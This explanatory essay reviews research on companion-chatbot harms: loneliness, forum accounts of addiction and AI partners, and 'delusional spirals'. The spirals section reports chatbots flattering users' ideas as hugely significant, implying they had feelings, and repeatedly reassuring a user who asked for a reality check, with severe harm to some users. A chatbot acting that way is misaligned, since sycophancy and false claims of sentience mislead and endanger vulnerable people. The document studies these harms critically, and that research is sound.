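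Language is also an imperfect measure of loneliness. The researchers trained software to recognize lonely posts using examples from a forum for lonely people, and it was right about 90% of the time in tests. But when lonely posts are rare, most of the posts it flags can be mistakes. If 1% of posts express loneliness and the software is right 90% of the time about both kinds of post, only about 8% of the posts it flags will be lonely. These errors may be more common in some groups than in others, in which case they won't fully cancel out when the groups are compared. The researchers collected people's entire Reddit histories, so a post thanking Replika for ending years of loneliness could count as a lonely one. People may also write more openly about their feelings because they have got used to doing so with a chatbot.

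The researchers interviewed 18 current users of companion chatbots. They described the chatbots as always available, never judgmental, and good for practising social situations, but also described relying on them too much and withdrawing from other people. They averaged about 6.7 on the three-question loneliness scale, which runs from 3 to 9, so they still felt some loneliness despite the comfort they described.

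Both sets of results could be accurate, since a chatbot can comfort someone in the evenings even as they grow lonelier over the year. Some interviewees noticed their own reliance and withdrawal but still valued the chatbot.

### Forums for quitting and forums for love

Unprompted posts about chatbots show which effects stand out to the people who write them. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026) analyses 334 Reddit entries by people who felt addicted. These users described being hooked on role-play as an escape, a chatbot as a companion, or an endless chain of questions and answers. Teenagers posting about Character.AI wrote about lost sleep, falling grades and strained relationships, and about quitting and then going back.

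Most of these harms are easy to notice. A teenager knows that she was awake at three in the morning, and she can see from a school report how her grades have changed. Someone who deletes an app and reinstalls it the same night has good evidence that she finds it hard to stop. A slight rise in loneliness is much less likely to appear in such posts.

By contrast, Pataranutaporn, Karny and colleagues (2025) found mostly positive accounts when they analysed the top posts in "My Boyfriend is AI", a Reddit community for people with AI partners. Some users reported relief from loneliness.

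Both pictures could come from the same population. Suppose 800 of 1,000 heavy users are happy with their chatbot and 200 are not.

| | Happy users who post | Unhappy users who post | Share of posters who are happy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forum for people with AI partners | 80 | 2 | 98% |
| Forum for people trying to quit | 4 | 20 | 17% |

Neither forum's figure is close to the true 80%. A researcher who combined the two would get 79%, but only by luck, because the result depends on how many people each forum attracts.

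Forums also influence what their members write. Someone who admits doubts about her AI boyfriend to people who love theirs may get little sympathy, and someone in a recovery forum may learn to call a habit an addiction. Studying the top posts further skews the sample toward what other members liked best. People who leave their AI partners probably leave the community too.

Heavy users' posts are good evidence that some of them recognize harm without being asked about it, and that some try to stop. Others say, in detail and after long experience, that a chatbot has made their lives better. Posts alone can't show how many people are in each group, or which of them are right that the chatbot was the cause.

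### Delusional spirals

Psychiatrists define a delusion as a belief that doesn't change despite conflicting evidence. Someone with a delusion about a chatbot can't reliably judge whether the chatbot is harming her, because the belief affects how she interprets any sign of harm. Since 2025, researchers and journalists have described "delusional spirals", in which a chatbot's replies help a user develop such beliefs over long conversations.

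*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analysed 391,562 messages from 19 users. The users or their families had come forward because they believed a chatbot had caused psychological harm. Nine of the logs involved baseless scientific theories, such as ways to travel faster than light. Nine involved discussions of AI sentience, four a belief in one's own supernatural powers, and three a feeling of being watched. All 19 users treated the chatbot as sentient at some point.

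At the time, these users seem to have valued the conversations highly. One thanked the chatbot for being "the best mental lab partner". The chatbots encouraged this. In 37.5% of their messages, they described the user or the user's ideas as highly significant, for instance by saying an idea was the kind that becomes worth billions. In 21.2%, they implied that they had feelings or consciousness. Conversations continued for more than twice as long after messages expressing romantic interest as they did otherwise. A company that treated long conversations as a sign of satisfaction would have counted some of these as successes.

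A language model did most of the classifying, and its labels matched those of human judges on 78% of a test sample. The researchers included only logs that showed signs of delusion and had no comparison group, so the percentages describe these 19 people, not chatbot users in general. *DelusionEval* (2026) tested current chatbots by giving them conversation histories from 18 people who had been through delusional spirals, and the chatbots still behaved in ways typical of those spirals.

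One of the 19 users died by suicide while messaging a chatbot. Studies that rely on users' own later accounts leave out users who have died, which is one reason to ask relatives too. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) uses 185 reports collected by the Human Line Project, a support group. Users wrote 95 of them, and relatives, partners, friends and others wrote 90. Clinicians judged that 102 described delusions.

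The percentages in the table follow from the totals and gaps that the researchers report.

| Mentioned in the report | Users' own reports | Other people's reports |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of insight | 22% | 60% |
| Isolation | 31% | 84% |

This may partly be evidence that other people see what users miss, since a person who lacks insight can't easily report lacking it. But the two columns describe different people. Relatives may be more likely to write in about severe cases, and a user who reports harm from a chatbot has already recovered enough insight to think it occurred. To compare what each side noticed, researchers would need reports from both the user and a relative about the same case.

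For the same reason, we can't tell from the reports who usually notices a problem first. In some cases a partner may have been alarmed for months before the user saw anything wrong, and in others the user may have come to doubt the chatbot before telling anyone. The researchers don't say when partners became alarmed or when users began to have doubts.

The reports also don't show how often people recover. Eight mentioned recovery and 30 mentioned continuing symptoms, but most mentioned neither, and the form didn't ask relatives about recovery directly. Nor does the number of cases show how common delusional spirals are. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) puts the Human Line Project's collection at almost 300 cases, but these come only from people who found the group and chose to report. Most of the reported harms began between April and September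 2025, which may reflect GPT-4o's sycophantic update, a memory feature released that April, or the growing number of users.

Clinical case reports contain more medical detail, and they often include other possible causes. Caldwell and Ho (2025), summarized in *Lost in Delusion* (2026), describe a 41-year-old man with delusions of persecution and grandeur about AI. He had used AI for long hours at work, but he had also been taking hormone supplements and hardly sleeping, and he had a history of drug-induced psychosis. Moore and colleagues cite a search of psychiatric case notes that found 38 patients whose chatbot use may have harmed their mental health. The cause is uncertain because a person who is becoming psychotic for other reasons might also start talking to a chatbot all night.

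Pierre and colleagues (2025) described a 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis who came to believe she could communicate with her dead brother through a chatbot, which had reassured her that she wasn't crazy. She had been sleeping too little and taking prescribed stimulants. The delusions went away in hospital, where she was treated with antipsychotic medication. They came back three months later, after she had stopped the medication, resumed the stimulants and continued her intense chatbot use. Several things changed each time, so the case doesn't show which mattered most.

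Other people have realized a belief was false by checking it with someone or something outside the conversation. In August 2025 the New York Times reported on Allan Brooks, a Canadian who spent three weeks convinced that he and ChatGPT had made a revolutionary mathematical discovery. He had doubts and asked ChatGPT for a reality check more than 50 times, but it reassured him each time. He stopped believing in the discovery after he described it to Google's chatbot, Gemini, which told him it was almost certainly not real. Unlike ChatGPT, Gemini had not been affirming the idea for three weeks, though a second chatbot won't always disagree with the first.
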